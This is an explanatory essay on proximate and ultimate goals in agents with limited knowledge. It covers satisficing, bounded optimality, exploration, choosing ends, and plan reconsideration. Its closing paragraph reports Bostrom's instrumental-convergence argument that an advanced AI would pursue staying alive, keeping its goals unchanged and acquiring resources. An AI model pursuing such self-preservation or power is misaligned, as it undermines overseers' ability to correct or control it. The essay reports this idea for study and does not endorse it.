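# Proximate and ultimate goals in agents with limited knowledge and computing power

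## Ultimate goals, proximate goals and limited agents

Economists, biologists and AI researchers use *agent* for anything that takes in information and chooses what to do, such as a person, a bee, a firm or a program. An agent's *ultimate goal* is whatever finally determines how well it has done. For a person, that could be a good life; for a program, the score its designer keeps; for an animal, the number of its offspring that survive. *Proximate goals* are the more immediate aims that guide the agent now and should serve the ultimate goal.

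Someone who wants a long and healthy life might decide to walk for an hour every day. The walk is a proximate goal. It helps them choose how to spend this afternoon because they can tell whether they have walked for an hour, while they can't work out how the afternoon will affect their arteries at eighty. Buying boots in order to walk is a *subgoal*, a proximate goal that is one step in a plan for a further goal. The person is guessing that walking will lengthen their healthy life, and they could be wrong for decades before noticing.

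Most agents, like the walker, are *bounded agents*. They have limited information, memory, time and computing power, so they cannot trace each act to its final result.

### The biologist's use of the same words

Biologists use the same two adjectives for causes, a distinction the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in 1961. The proximate explanation for why a warbler flies south in late August is that shorter days change its physiology and a spell of cold weather then sets it off. The ultimate explanation is that, historically, warblers that stayed north ran out of insects and left fewer descendants. Both explanations are true, and neither requires the bird to want anything. Goals differ from these causes because pursuing a proximate goal can fail to serve the ultimate one, as when the walker keeps up the daily hour on a damaged knee.

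The two vocabularies do meet where natural selection sets the standard. *Made to Measure* (Bullock and Todd, 1999), a study of how minds fit their environments, treats reproduction as the ultimate task of every adaptation and lists nearer ones, such as pumping blood, finding food and seducing a mate. It also shows how easily one can pick the wrong nearer measure, such as accuracy in judging mates. A peahen's offspring depend on what she does with her judgements, and she may judge two suitors with equal accuracy but gain much more from one judgement than from the other. Recognising a poor mate saves her from a long and demanding investment, while recognising a good one only saves her from passing him over.

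### Why a limited agent cannot simply maximise

The textbook theory of rational choice has no need of proximate goals. It tells the agent to consider every option and take the one with the highest *expected utility*. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For an option $P$ with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$,

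$$V(P)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets, each of which either loses €10 or wins €20. The first has even chances, and the second loses two times in three. If utility is just money, the first bet is worth ½(−10) + ½(20) = €5 and the second is worth €0. A well-known theorem supports expected utility theory. If an agent can rank all its options consistently, values nothing infinitely more than anything else, and does not reverse its ranking of two options when the same third option is mixed into both, then its preferences match the ranking that some utility function would give.

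*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, lists what complying requires of an agent: an exact description of every possible outcome, with no unanticipated consequences; a definite value for each outcome; a complete ranking of them all; and either certainty or definite probabilities about which outcomes each action leads to. Simon knew of no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, when a choice is complex, though he conceded that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. In chess, for example, he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations.

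Even a purely logical question can take more computation than its answer is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

### Aspiration levels and satisficing

Simon proposed that a bounded agent sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, without ranking them any further. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer of at least that much. Psychologists call such a threshold an *aspiration level*. Simon used the term *satisficing* for searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it.

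Simon himself raised the obvious objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers $25,000. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. He also replied that where extra money adds little utility, a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation to the real one. Neither reply covers a seller who holds both offers at once, but that seller has finished searching and only has to compare two numbers.

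The standard also determines how long the search lasts. Suppose one offer in five reaches $15,000 and one in fifty reaches $25,000. A seller who holds out for $15,000 will see five offers on average before selling, and one who holds out for $25,000 will see fifty.

When acts have uncertain results, the agent first picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an act whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Simon thought chess players do roughly this. They look for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, and they ignore nearly everything else. He tried this on two middle-game positions and cut the $10^{24}$ variations to fewer than 100. That is a small sample, and he noted that the method works only if a good share of the won positions are clearly won. Such a move may not exist, but a player who finds one can stop without estimating how much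 effort further thought would take, because no move can rate higher than satisfactory on a two-valued scale.

If nothing meets the standard, the agent can lower the standard or look for new options. Simon expected that the more persistent an organism is, the more it changes the set of options it considers and the less it changes its aspirations. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes his passage on this while turning the idea into an algorithm.

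The same 1955 paper drops the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of outcomes. An outcome can have several values, one for each thing the agent cares about, with no rule for converting one into another. Machine-learning engineers often work this way, for example by maximising a classifier's accuracy while requiring only that its false-alarm rate, coverage and running time meet fixed standards.

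### A creature in a maze

In 1956 Simon described a satisficing creature in a branching maze with food at a few of the junctions. It wanders at random until it sees food, walks to the food, eats, and wanders again. Whether it survives depends on four quantities: the share $p$ of junctions that hold food, the number $d$ of paths leading on from each junction, the number $v$ of moves ahead that it can see, and the number $H$ of moves it can make between meals without starving.

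Each move brings $d^v$ new junctions into view. The creature needs up to $v$ moves to reach food once it has seen it, so it must see some within $H-v$ moves. In that time it inspects $(H-v)\,d^v$ junctions, and it starves only if every one of them is empty:

$$\Pr(\text{starve})=(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}.$$

Simon based a short story on the model and reprinted it in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle where each room has four or five one-way glass doors and he can see five or six doors ahead. With $d=4$ and $v=5$, each new room shows him 1,024 others for the first time. If one room in 10,000 has a laid table and Hugo can pass through 105 rooms between meals, he will usually see a table after about ten rooms, and his chance of starving before the next meal is about one in 28,000.

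A modest increase in how far Hugo can see reduces his risk more than any plausible increase in how long he can go without food, and neither requires planning. If he could go a fifth longer without food (126 rooms instead of 105), his risk would fall to about one in 240,000. If he could instead see a fifth farther (six doors instead of five), it would fall to about one in $4\times10^{17}$. If he could see only four doors, it would be one in 13.

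The formula assumes that food is scattered at random and that every step reveals new rooms. If the tables came in clusters, the rooms Hugo sees together would tend to be empty together, and his risk would rise. On an open grid, a wanderer also doubles back over ground it has already seen. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a simulation loosely based on the 1956 paper, finds that vision and fairly direct movement both matter for efficient search where resources are rare.

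The design extends to several needs. The creature can have a store of water beside its store of food, each with its own alarm. It attends to whichever store runs low and never has to decide how many meals a drink is worth. If each need alone carries a risk of one in 28,000, the two together carry at most about one in 14,000, as long as meeting one need does not interfere with meeting the other. That depends on spare time, and Hugo has plenty, since his diary shows about three hours a day of looking for food and ten of idling. Without that spare time, the needs would compete and he would need a rule of priority. Simon later argued that a planner can do without final goals, but the creature in the maze does have one, to stay alive, though it never consults that goal.

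### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing gives an agent a rule for when to stop searching, but doesn't show whether a completely different way of choosing would have done better. Russell and Subramanian made this complaint from computer science in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), objecting that theorists had worked out the best aspiration level for certain problems but had held the rest of the agent's design fixed.

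Their paper reviews the other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best available act at every instant, which no real machine can do, because computing takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually arrives at the act that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of that kind picks the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. One proposed fix is for the agent to take thinking time into account and choose the best amount of thought for each decision. But that calculation takes time too, and Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original decision.

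They get out of this by grading programs instead of acts. A machine $M$ can run some set of programs $L_M$. Run each of them in the environment $E$ and measure how well the machine does. The *bounded-optimal* program is the one that does best:

$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M} V(l,M,E).$$

They illustrate the idea with a mail-sorting plant. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a letter passes the camera every second. A careful routine can read 99% of addresses but needs two seconds for each, so it misses every other letter and sorts 49.5% of the mail. A crude routine can read only 90% of addresses but takes less than a second for each, so it sorts 90% of the mail and is the better program on this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the careful routine would be better because it would keep up with the letters and sort 99% of them.

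The agent does not have to find its own best program or know that it has it. A designer can find it, or a long process of selection can get part of the way. The hard computation still has to happen outside the agent, and the 1995 constructions cover only a simple class of machines. Because $V$ measures results, the best program need not contain the ultimate goal. An animal that simply pursues food may leave more offspring than one with an equally capable brain that tries to calculate how its actions will affect its number of offspring.

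### Using what one knows and finding out more

An agent guided by proximate goals also has to decide how much to rely on what it already knows. *Exploitation* means using that knowledge to gain as much as possible now, while *exploration* means giving up some immediate gain to learn or to find new options.

Suppose a diner's usual café is worth 6 points of enjoyment per visit. A new café has a one in four chance of being worth 10 points a visit and a three in four chance of being worth 2, and one lunch there is enough to find out which. That first visit yields ¼(10) + ¾(2) = 4 points on average, less than the usual café. But the diner can then return to the new café if it is good and go back to the old one if it is bad, so every later lunch is worth ¼(10) + ¾(6) = 7 points on average. With $n$ lunches left, trying the new café first yields an average of $4+7(n-1)$ points, compared with $6n$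 for never trying it. The difference is $n-3$, so trying the new café is better on average when more than three lunches remain.

| Lunches left | Familiar café every time | New café first | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 67 | +7 |
| 50 | 300 | 347 | +47 |

The new café is the same in every row. It is the worse bet for any one lunch, and it becomes worth trying only because the diner can use the answer at later lunches. If meals varied from day to day, one visit would not show which café was better, and the diner would need more lunches to make up for the points lost by trying the new café. The aspiration level also matters. A satisficer whose standard is 5 points stays with the familiar café for life, while one whose standard is 8 tries the new café and, three times in four, has to lower the standard to 6.

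Researchers who build learning programs describe problems like this one with four terms. The *state* is the current situation, which here includes the number of lunches left, how good the new café is, and what the diner knows about it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "try the new café if more than three lunches remain, and afterwards go wherever was better". The policy can depend only on what the agent has perceived, which is usually less than the full state. The diner, for example, cannot see how good the new café is before eating there. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and a program that learns from reward adjusts its policy to increase the total.

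Sometimes there are two such numbers. The *objective reward* measures how well the agent does by the standard of its designer or natural selection, and the *internal reward* is what the agent itself tries to maximise. For example, a designer might care about the diner's health but build a diner that maximises taste.

### How proximate goals fail

A proximate goal can fail because it conflicts with another one, even if either would have been harmless alone. Hugo, for example, comes to dislike certain murals. One day, when he is moderately hungry, he sees a distant dining table at the end of a row of rooms he finds ugly. He turns aside to look for a prettier route to another meal, finds none, and has to go through the ugly rooms after all.

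Other proximate goals never served the ultimate goal in the first place. Bullock and Todd describe students choosing between two professors for advice on job offers. One professor is right about 80% of all possible pairs of universities and the other about 70%. "Ask whoever is right more often" sounds like a safe rule, but it was a bad one from the start if the better-informed professor's mistakes fall on the offers that come up most often or matter most. The cure is to test the rule against what one cares about before adopting it. (Such a simpler measure, standing in for the thing that matters, is a *proxy*.)

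That test would not have detected a goal that works for years and then stops working. The daily walk was good for the walker until the walker's knee gave out, and only a later check could show that it no longer was. Hugo's downfall follows the same pattern. He begins to keep records of which colours of room lead to which foods, and for a while they save him time. Then he starts scoring each day, with 10 or 15 points for a favourite food, a bonus of 5 if he has not had it lately, and a large penalty for settling for a dull table. Soon he is walking twenty or thirty miles a day, his scores are falling, and he is losing weight even though the castle is full of food. He recovers when he can no longer bear to open the notebook.

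## Arguments about forming goals before knowing what one wants

The walker wanted a long and healthy life and Hugo needed to eat, so each could check a proximate goal against something settled. People making large decisions often have nothing so definite. In *Choosing Ends* (2008), a revision of a 1994 essay, the philosopher David Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which one. She wants a good life, but she can't decide from that alone whether to become a surgeon or a jazz guitarist, because what would make her life good depends partly on what she comes to care about.

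Decision theorists mostly take an agent's goals as given and study how to reach them. One argument supports this approach. To choose a goal for a reason, Kate has to compare the candidates by some standard, and wanting to meet that standard is a goal she already has. If she chose that goal too, she needed an earlier one to choose it by, and so on back to a goal she never chose. The philosopher Bernard Williams accordingly held that there must always be some reason with no further reason behind it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that nobody can ask how to live without already caring about something. If this *prior-end objection* is right, Kate can work out how to get what she wants, but her most basic wants are just facts about her.

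### Leaving a good position for the next choice

In a chapter on social planning added to *The Sciences of the Artificial* in 1981, Simon argued that people could plan without final goals. A city plan takes decades to carry out, nobody can foresee most of its effects, and the people who end up living with it will want things that its designers didn't. In effect, the designers set the starting conditions for whoever plans next. Simon concluded that so-called final goals are standards for choosing those conditions.

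Simon's example was the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh. Architects argued over whether the new buildings looked good, but he thought it mattered more that the project showed the city could have an attractive and workable centre. That encouraged further building, which changed the city and its residents' attitudes. He compared the process to painting in oils, where each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas about what the picture should become.

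On this view, Kate can look for the next step that will leave her best placed to choose a career at twenty-two, instead of trying to work out now which one will suit her for forty years. A biology degree would keep medicine, research and teaching open, and she could still play the guitar in the evenings. Touring with a band would teach her more about music but might make it harder to enter medical school later. Simon suggested that people leave their successors as many options as possible, few commitments that they cannot undo, more knowledge and a greater capacity for experience.

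A defender of the prior-end objection will reply that wanting options is itself a goal. It is, but Kate can have it without knowing what she will use the options for, so she can start with it. It gives her only limited guidance, because she can't value her options by counting them. A degree that leads to a hundred jobs she would hate is worth less to her than one that leads to two she might love. An open option, like the diner's new café, is also useful only if she learns something about it while she can still use it. And training as a surgeon takes so many years that she eventually has to give up the option of other careers.

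Simon also suggested that people can search guided only by what strikes them as new or interesting. They seek out new experiences even though they know these will probably change their standards.

### Treating goals as hypotheses

James March, an organisation theorist who had worked with Simon, had already built a programme on a similar idea. In his 1971 essay *The Technology of Foolishness*, he described three articles of faith in modern society: that people have purposes before they act, that they should act consistently with their beliefs and social roles, and that they should decide by working out the probable effects of each action instead of relying on intuition or tradition. March did not want people to give these up. He thought they helped people pursue goals but did not explain how people come to have interesting ones.

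March proposed that people treat their goals as hypotheses. Someone who doubts a goal can act for a while as if they wanted something else and see what they make of the experience. He called this play, meaning that a person deliberately suspends their usual rules for a time to try out others. He also advised tolerating some hypocrisy, because a person who talks better than they behave may be experimenting with becoming better.

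March returned to the problem in 1978, in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, which opens with a student asking whether decision theory might make people's actual choices worse. March pointed out that a rational choice depends on two guesses, one about what an action will lead to and one about how the agent will feel about the results when they arrive. Researchers had worked hard to improve the first guess and had mostly assumed that the second was easy. *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005) connects the two papers, presenting foolishness as a complement to existing techniques for predicting consequences.

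Following March, Kate would spend a summer as a hospital volunteer, telling everyone that she is going into medicine, and perhaps another summer playing in a band. This resembles the diner's lunch at the new café, but there is an important difference. The diner's tastes stayed fixed, so one lunch could show how good the café was. Kate's summers may change her tastes, and years of training almost certainly will. Suppose that she rates the two careers out of ten at three points in her possible lives (the numbers are invented):

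| Career | Kate now | Kate after ten years in medicine | Kate after ten years in music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Jazz guitarist | 7 | 3 | 8 |

Kate's present tastes favor music, but whichever career she chooses, she will later think that she chose well. She also can't decide by comparing the two numbers, 9 and 8, because they come from people with different tastes, and comparing them requires a standard that neither of them holds.

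This is a serious problem for March, because a hypothesis is only worth testing if the test could go against it, and people tend to grow fond of whatever they have put time into. Kate can partly avoid the problem by giving more weight to bad results than to good ones. If she enjoys her summer in the hospital, she may only have got used to it, but boredom would tell her more because it would go against her tendency to like what she has chosen. March's method is therefore better at ruling out goals than at confirming them.

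### Exploring without a destination

In *Reaching Into the Unknown* (2018), the psychologist Davood Gozli and the philosopher Nevia Dolcini think that an agent engaged in March's play still has goals. They point out that one action usually has several goals at different levels. A person moves a finger to flip a switch, flips the switch to light the room, and lights the room to read in comfort. In exploitation, the agent relies on links between such goals that it already knows. In exploration, it still controls the nearer results but can't control the more distant ones, or isn't trying to.

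Their example is going home from work. Someone who takes an unfamiliar route still means to turn left at this corner, cross at that one, and get home. They may also vaguely hope to find something interesting on the way. If they come across an art gallery, visiting it becomes a goal they can have on other days.

Gozli and Dolcini use the same distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2015), in which people moved a dot around a computer screen. Some participants had to hit a small square as often as possible, while others could move the dot however they liked. The experimenters called the free version the "no-goal condition", and the people in it felt more strongly that they were in control of the dot. Gozli and Dolcini reply that these people did have goals, such as moving the dot this way or that, but had no further target. The finding is compatible with this reading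 but doesn't establish it, since nobody measured the participants' moment-to-moment intentions.

Kate's summer in the hospital fits the pattern. She means to take a patient's blood pressure and to find the right ward, and she can tell whether she has succeeded without knowing what larger purpose these tasks serve. As she works, she may discover that she likes calming frightened people, and this may become a goal she could not have listed in advance.

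So exploring does require prior goals, as the objection says, but they can be small and have little to do with the goal that results. Gozli and Dolcini add that exploitation depends on earlier exploration, because people can't flip a switch in order to light a room until they have learned that the switch does that. Their account explains how Kate learns that a goal is available to her, but it doesn't explain whether she should adopt it, since the gallery might be a waste of an evening.

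### Choosing a goal in order to have one

Schmidtz does try to explain why she should adopt it. He first distinguishes the reasons someone might want to run two miles. If they want to run for its own sake, the run is a *final end*. If they want to run as a means to good health, it is an *instrumental end*. If they want some exercise, it is a *constitutive end*, because the run is itself the exercise and not exactly a means to it.

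He then adds the *maieutic end*, from the Greek word for midwifery, a goal that one achieves by acquiring other goals. Kate wants to settle on a career. When she decides to become a surgeon, she achieves that goal and gains a new one. Choosing surgery is a means to something she already wanted, so the choice can be rational in the ordinary sense.

Schmidtz argues that people can choose a goal for one reason and pursue it for another, so Kate need not always want to be a surgeon only as a means to having a career. He might have nurtured a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he expects to want to write after he retires. If Kate pursued surgery purely for prestige, she would lose her reason for it when she stopped caring about prestige. But she has already satisfied her teenage wish to settle on a career, and surgery can go on mattering to her without that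 wish.

Schmidtz considers a harder version of this worry. Even after she has a career, Kate presumably still wants things to live for, and perhaps her career and marriage are only means to that. He asks what would happen if her husband died. If her devotion to him were only a way of having someone to live for, it should end as soon as he could no longer serve that purpose, and she could start looking for a replacement. But people don't grieve like that, and her devotion to him has become independent of the need that first led her to look for a husband.

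None of this yet answers the prior-end objection, because Kate still needed to want a career before she could choose one. According to Schmidtz, people want careers because they want something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens their will to survive, and they want to survive because they are built that way. If the explanation stopped there, Williams would be right, since survival would be a goal that nobody chose and nothing justified.

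But Schmidtz thinks that the wish to survive also needs support. Its strength varies over a person's life, and it weakens in people who have nothing to survive for. Once Kate loves surgery, she has a reason to stay alive that she didn't have before. The chain then becomes a circle. She chose surgery to have something to live for, which helps her to survive, and surviving lets her practise surgery. He argues that the circle is harmless because each link is a factual claim that could be false. The original instinct is needed only to get the process started.

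The reply does show that Kate's starting point need not remain her final standard, and that an unchosen wish can lead her to goals it didn't contain. Schmidtz concedes that no set of goals starts out fully justified, so the circle takes time to close. He also offers no data for the link between having things to live for and surviving, though someone who doubts that link could start from a wish to be happy or to avoid boredom. The bigger difficulty is that Kate could close the same circle with jazz, so the argument gives her a reason to have some final end but no reason to prefer surgery.

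### Comparing possible lives

Schmidtz suggests rougher standards for choosing a goal: how much it would give Kate to live for, whether she could become good at it, and whether it would be hard enough to hold her interest without overwhelming her. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so music is unlikely to satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. A goal's importance isn't decisive. Ending world hunger matters more than coaching a children's football team, but someone who finds ending hunger hopeless may get more to live for from coaching.

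Schmidtz's example of a chess grandmaster shows how these standards help with the table of Kate's ratings. The grandmaster is completely satisfied with a life of chess, but partly because he has lost the ability to care about anything else. His satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that he chose well. Kate can similarly set aside the ratings of 9 and 8 and ask which career would leave her more able to care about other things, and less likely to have nothing if she tires of it. She still brings this standard with her, but it is better than her later satisfaction because the choice of career doesn't automatically meet it.

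Sometimes these questions will leave surgery and another career tied. Schmidtz thinks Kate should then pick one and hope to grow into it. He compares her to a car buyer who cannot identify a best car but can tell that further delay is not worthwhile. This is satisficing applied to final ends, except that the choice helps to create the standard by which Kate will later judge it. Schmidtz (2025), in *Assumptions in Decision Science*, adds that people rarely know what a perfect outcome would be and don't need to, since they can usually tell what would be better than their present situation.

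### Aspiring to values one does not yet grasp

Schmidtz's Kate knows that she has a gap to fill, whereas the philosopher Agnes Callard is interested in people who are drawn towards something in particular before they understand what is good about it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) describes a person who wants to love classical music but finds it dull. This person pinches herself to stay awake at concerts and promises to meet a friend there so that she won't go to the cinema instead. She doesn't yet respond to the music as a music lover would, but she isn't merely pretending.

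Callard calls such a person an *aspirant* and says she acts on a *proleptic reason*, a reason with two sides. One side is something she already cares about, such as her teacher's approval. The other is the value of the music, which she will appreciate properly only once she has learned to hear it.

The prior-end objection reappears here as a dilemma that Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Kate's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already valued. If they don't, they came to her by accident or from outside, and she didn't choose them. The same problem applies to her earlier values, and tracing them back eventually leads to an infant who couldn't choose anything. Callard thinks the dilemma also defeats Michael Bratman's proposal that a person can settle what they ought to do by committing to one of several equally good pursuits.

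Callard's solution is to deny that the earlier self has to supply the standard. The new self must be connected to the old one but have values that don't depend on the old self's. These requirements conflict only if the later values have to depend on the earlier ones. Callard reverses the dependence, so that the surgeon Kate is trying to become sets the standard by which her efforts as a student succeed or fail. The student's desires and beliefs cause her to study, and what the surgeon will understand determines whether those desires and beliefs were any good, so the future doesn't have to cause the past.

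Aspiring differs from filling in the details of a vague goal. Someone who wants an entertaining evening, but hasn't decided between a party and a quiet film, knows enough to finish work in the afternoon. Kate, by contrast, can't be sure that she wants what she is working towards, so she relies on teachers to tell her whether she is doing well. Callard contrasts such learners with a banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. The banker needed courage, but he had little to learn about what he wanted.

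Callard's account explains how Kate can work towards surgery for its own sake before she knows what it is like, which Schmidtz does not explain. It helps less with choosing between careers. Kate could become a surgeon or a guitarist, and either future Kate would approve of the steps that led to her. But neither exists yet, and neither can tell the present Kate which of them to try to become. A student who drops out in her third year may never become someone who could show that the attempt was justified.

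On Callard's view, an aspirant starts with an inkling of a value that she partly appreciates. A defender of the prior-end objection can answer that an inkling is already something Kate cares about, and this seems right. But the objection then establishes much less than it first appeared to, because although Kate must begin by caring about something, that concern can be slight and mistaken in its details, and she can come to regard it as a poor guide to what she was after.

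### Goals as models of a desired world

If Kate begins with an inkling, it is unlikely to be a utility function, which would have to cover even careers she has never heard of. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes describing an intelligent agent's goals as *goal-models* instead. A goal-model represents how the agent wants the world to be, just as its world model represents how it thinks the world is.

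Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". An architect with a cathedral in mind knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but might have no idea how to score a very different cathedral, or whether to accept a 60% chance of one design over a 90% chance of another. The architect can still look at the work so far and change whatever is furthest from the plan. Kate might likewise have a detailed picture of herself in an operating theatre but no ranking of the other things she could do.

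This works best when the agent is close to the goal. Ngo compares a chief executive, who can steer a company by constant small corrections, with a school student who wants to become one. The student is too far from the goal to rely on small corrections and first has to choose between plans by how likely they are to succeed. Kate is in the student's position. She can't work out from her picture of the operating theatre which subjects to take, or whether to want that future rather than one playing the guitar.

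Ngo suggests that people make such choices by protecting their identities. They think of themselves as good, successful, or loved, and choose plans that fit. When a reader asked where the identities come from, the answer was that they fit earlier identities, which ultimately trace back to whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. Under this causal history, the prior-end objection is entirely correct, since nobody chooses their neurochemistry. The history also doesn't help Kate judge whether the identity she ended up with is worth keeping.

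This is also dangerous in practice. Ngo notes that people protect an identity partly by ignoring evidence against it. If Kate already thinks of herself as a born doctor, she will explain away her boring summer at the hospital, which was the only result March's method could have relied on.

Ngo calls the proposal inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world-model is. Another reader offered a simple working example, a program called a *decision transformer*. Engineers train it on recordings of, for example, people playing video games, until it can predict what a player will do next. They then have it predict the moves of a player who goes on to win, and use those predictions as its own moves. It plays fairly well and has no utility function. But it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to bring about a win, because it has learned which moves accompany winning, not which ones cause it.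 If Kate chose her actions this way, she might notice that successful surgeons study anatomy and drive expensive cars, and try to become one by buying an expensive car first.

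## Arguments about when to keep, change or hedge a goal

Suppose Kate has chosen surgery as a career. Over the next ten years she will hear about other jobs, meet people whose lives look better than hers, and have some very bad weeks. Reconsidering her choice each time would leave her little time to study anatomy, but if she never reconsiders it, she could spend forty years in a career she should have left after two.

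### Plans as filters

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that limited agents need plans. For example, Kate can want both to study tonight and to go to a concert, but she can't sensibly plan to do both if she knows that they clash. Once she plans to study, she can stop comparing options and start studying.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this argument into a program design in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). They worried that the world changes while an agent is thinking, so a long deliberation can solve a problem that no longer exists. In their design, the agent uses its plans to narrow its thinking in two ways. First, an agent that has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out whether to get it from the library or the shop. Second, when a new option comes up, the agent checks whether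 it clashes with an existing plan. If it does, the agent normally discards the option without weighing it.

They wanted plans to be sketchy, because details about the distant future are rarely worth working out. Sketchy plans also clash with one another less often. Someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, as long as they haven't already decided to pay for the book in cash.

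An agent that discarded every clashing option would be stuck with its mistakes, so the design includes a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which a clashing option gets a hearing anyway. Kate's conditions might include an injury to her hand or an offer from a famous band. Meeting a condition only reopens the question, and she may still decide to carry on. Bratman and colleagues distinguish five things that can happen when an option appears:

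| Does it clash with the plan? | Does it trigger the override? | What would deliberation favour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Changing the plan | The agent changes its plan |
| Yes | Yes | Keeping the plan | The agent thinks and carries on as before |
| Yes | No | Keeping the plan | The agent saves itself the thinking |
| Yes | No | Changing the plan | The agent misses a better option |
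| No | Makes no difference | Either | The agent weighs the option as usual |

A policy that sometimes misses better options can still be a good one. Suppose that Kate will come across 100 options that clash with her plan, that ten of them would each make her life 10 points better, and that thinking through any option makes it 2 points worse (all the numbers are invented). If she considers every option, she gains 100 points and loses 200. If she considers none, she gains and loses nothing. If an override lets through eight of the ten good options and ten of the ninety bad ones, she misses two improvements but gains 80 points and loses 36, for a net gain of 44.

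The advantage depends on thinking carrying a large penalty. If the penalty were a tenth of a point, considering everything would leave her 90 points ahead and the override only about 78. The pace of change also matters, and researchers have since compared more and less stubborn agents in simulated worlds that change at different speeds.

Bratman and colleagues didn't specify what the override's conditions should be. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that checking them must take less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. The check must also make mistakes, since a check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in at least one respect the agent can assess with almost no computation.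 If someone offered Kate a job at three times the salary, she could reconsider surgery without first investigating the hours or the colleagues. However, she could overlook a job that was somewhat better in every respect but outstanding in none.

### Sticking to a plan that no longer looks best

Many philosophers have been suspicious of this. If Kate's plan is still the best thing to do, she can follow it for that reason. If it no longer is, following it seems irrational. Either way, the plan itself seems to give her no reason to act.

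The philosopher Richard Holton replied with an account of *rational non-reconsideration*, set out most fully in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He noticed that temptation often changes what people believe as well as what they want. At four in the morning, during her third night shift in a row, Kate may sincerely judge that she should quit. If she reopens the question then, she will probably answer it badly. Holton thinks it is rational for her not to reopen it if her tendency not to reconsider is a reasonable one for her to have.

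He suggested some rules of thumb for telling good tendencies from bad ones. People should generally not reconsider a resolution because of the inclinations they formed it to resist, but they should reconsider it if its original purpose no longer applies. So the walker from earlier should ignore the rain, which was predictable, but reconsider the daily hour of walking if the knee starts to hurt.

This answer works well for someone who would change her mind if she thought about it, but it doesn't cover someone who has already thought carefully, after a night's sleep, and concluded that she should quit. Having once resolved to be a surgeon gives that person little reason to continue. In practice, Kate also can't tell by introspection whether her four o'clock judgement comes from exhaustion or is the first honest one she has made in months. She could decide now to review the question in June,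 when she'll be rested, and see whether she still thinks the same.

A critic can also ask why a generally good habit should excuse a bad result in a particular case. One theory judges habits by their results and particular choices by the habits behind them. Bratman thought this theory needed restricting as an account of rationality for reflective people, but he conjectured that the unrestricted version might suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources. That seems plausible for programs, because a designer must choose a program's habits in advance and can only grade them over many cases, as Russell and Subramanian did with the mail sorter. A person like Kate, however, can notice while following a habit that it is about to lead to a bad result.

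### Deciding how long to decide

Suppose June comes and Kate doesn't know whether her review will take a weekend or a month. She could spend an evening working it out, but she would first have to decide whether that was worth an evening. If every rational decision required an earlier rational decision about how to make it, she could never start.

The philosopher David Thorstad answers this regress by judging acts and deliberation separately. Deliberating is itself something Kate does, and it can be a good or bad use of her weekend whether or not she worked that out beforehand. So it can be rational for her to stop thinking on Sunday night because stopping is sensible by then, even if she hasn't proved that it is.

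A judgement of how well someone deliberated can differ from a judgement of how well they chose. Suppose Kate has five minutes to choose between jobs at two hospitals that look equally good, so she tosses a coin. She ends up at the hospital with the worse training programme, a fact she would have learned from a long document she had no time to read. She decided sensibly but took the worse job. Another applicant might deliberate badly, agonising for a month over a trivial difference, and still pick the better job.

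This stops the regress, but Kate still has no procedure for finding the right stopping point, since calculating it would require more deliberation. In practice she will stop because of a deadline, out of habit, or because she has run out of new thoughts. These rules are crude, but she can learn from experience which ones serve her well, and she doesn't need to learn this while making a decision.

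### Goals that are useful for almost anything

Kate might also hedge by pursuing things that will be useful whatever she turns out to want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed five goals of this kind: staying alive, keeping one's ultimate goals unchanged, becoming better at thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. He argued that these would help a future AI system much more intelligent than people, even if nobody knew what it ultimately wanted, so it would probably pursue them. He called this *instrumental convergence*.

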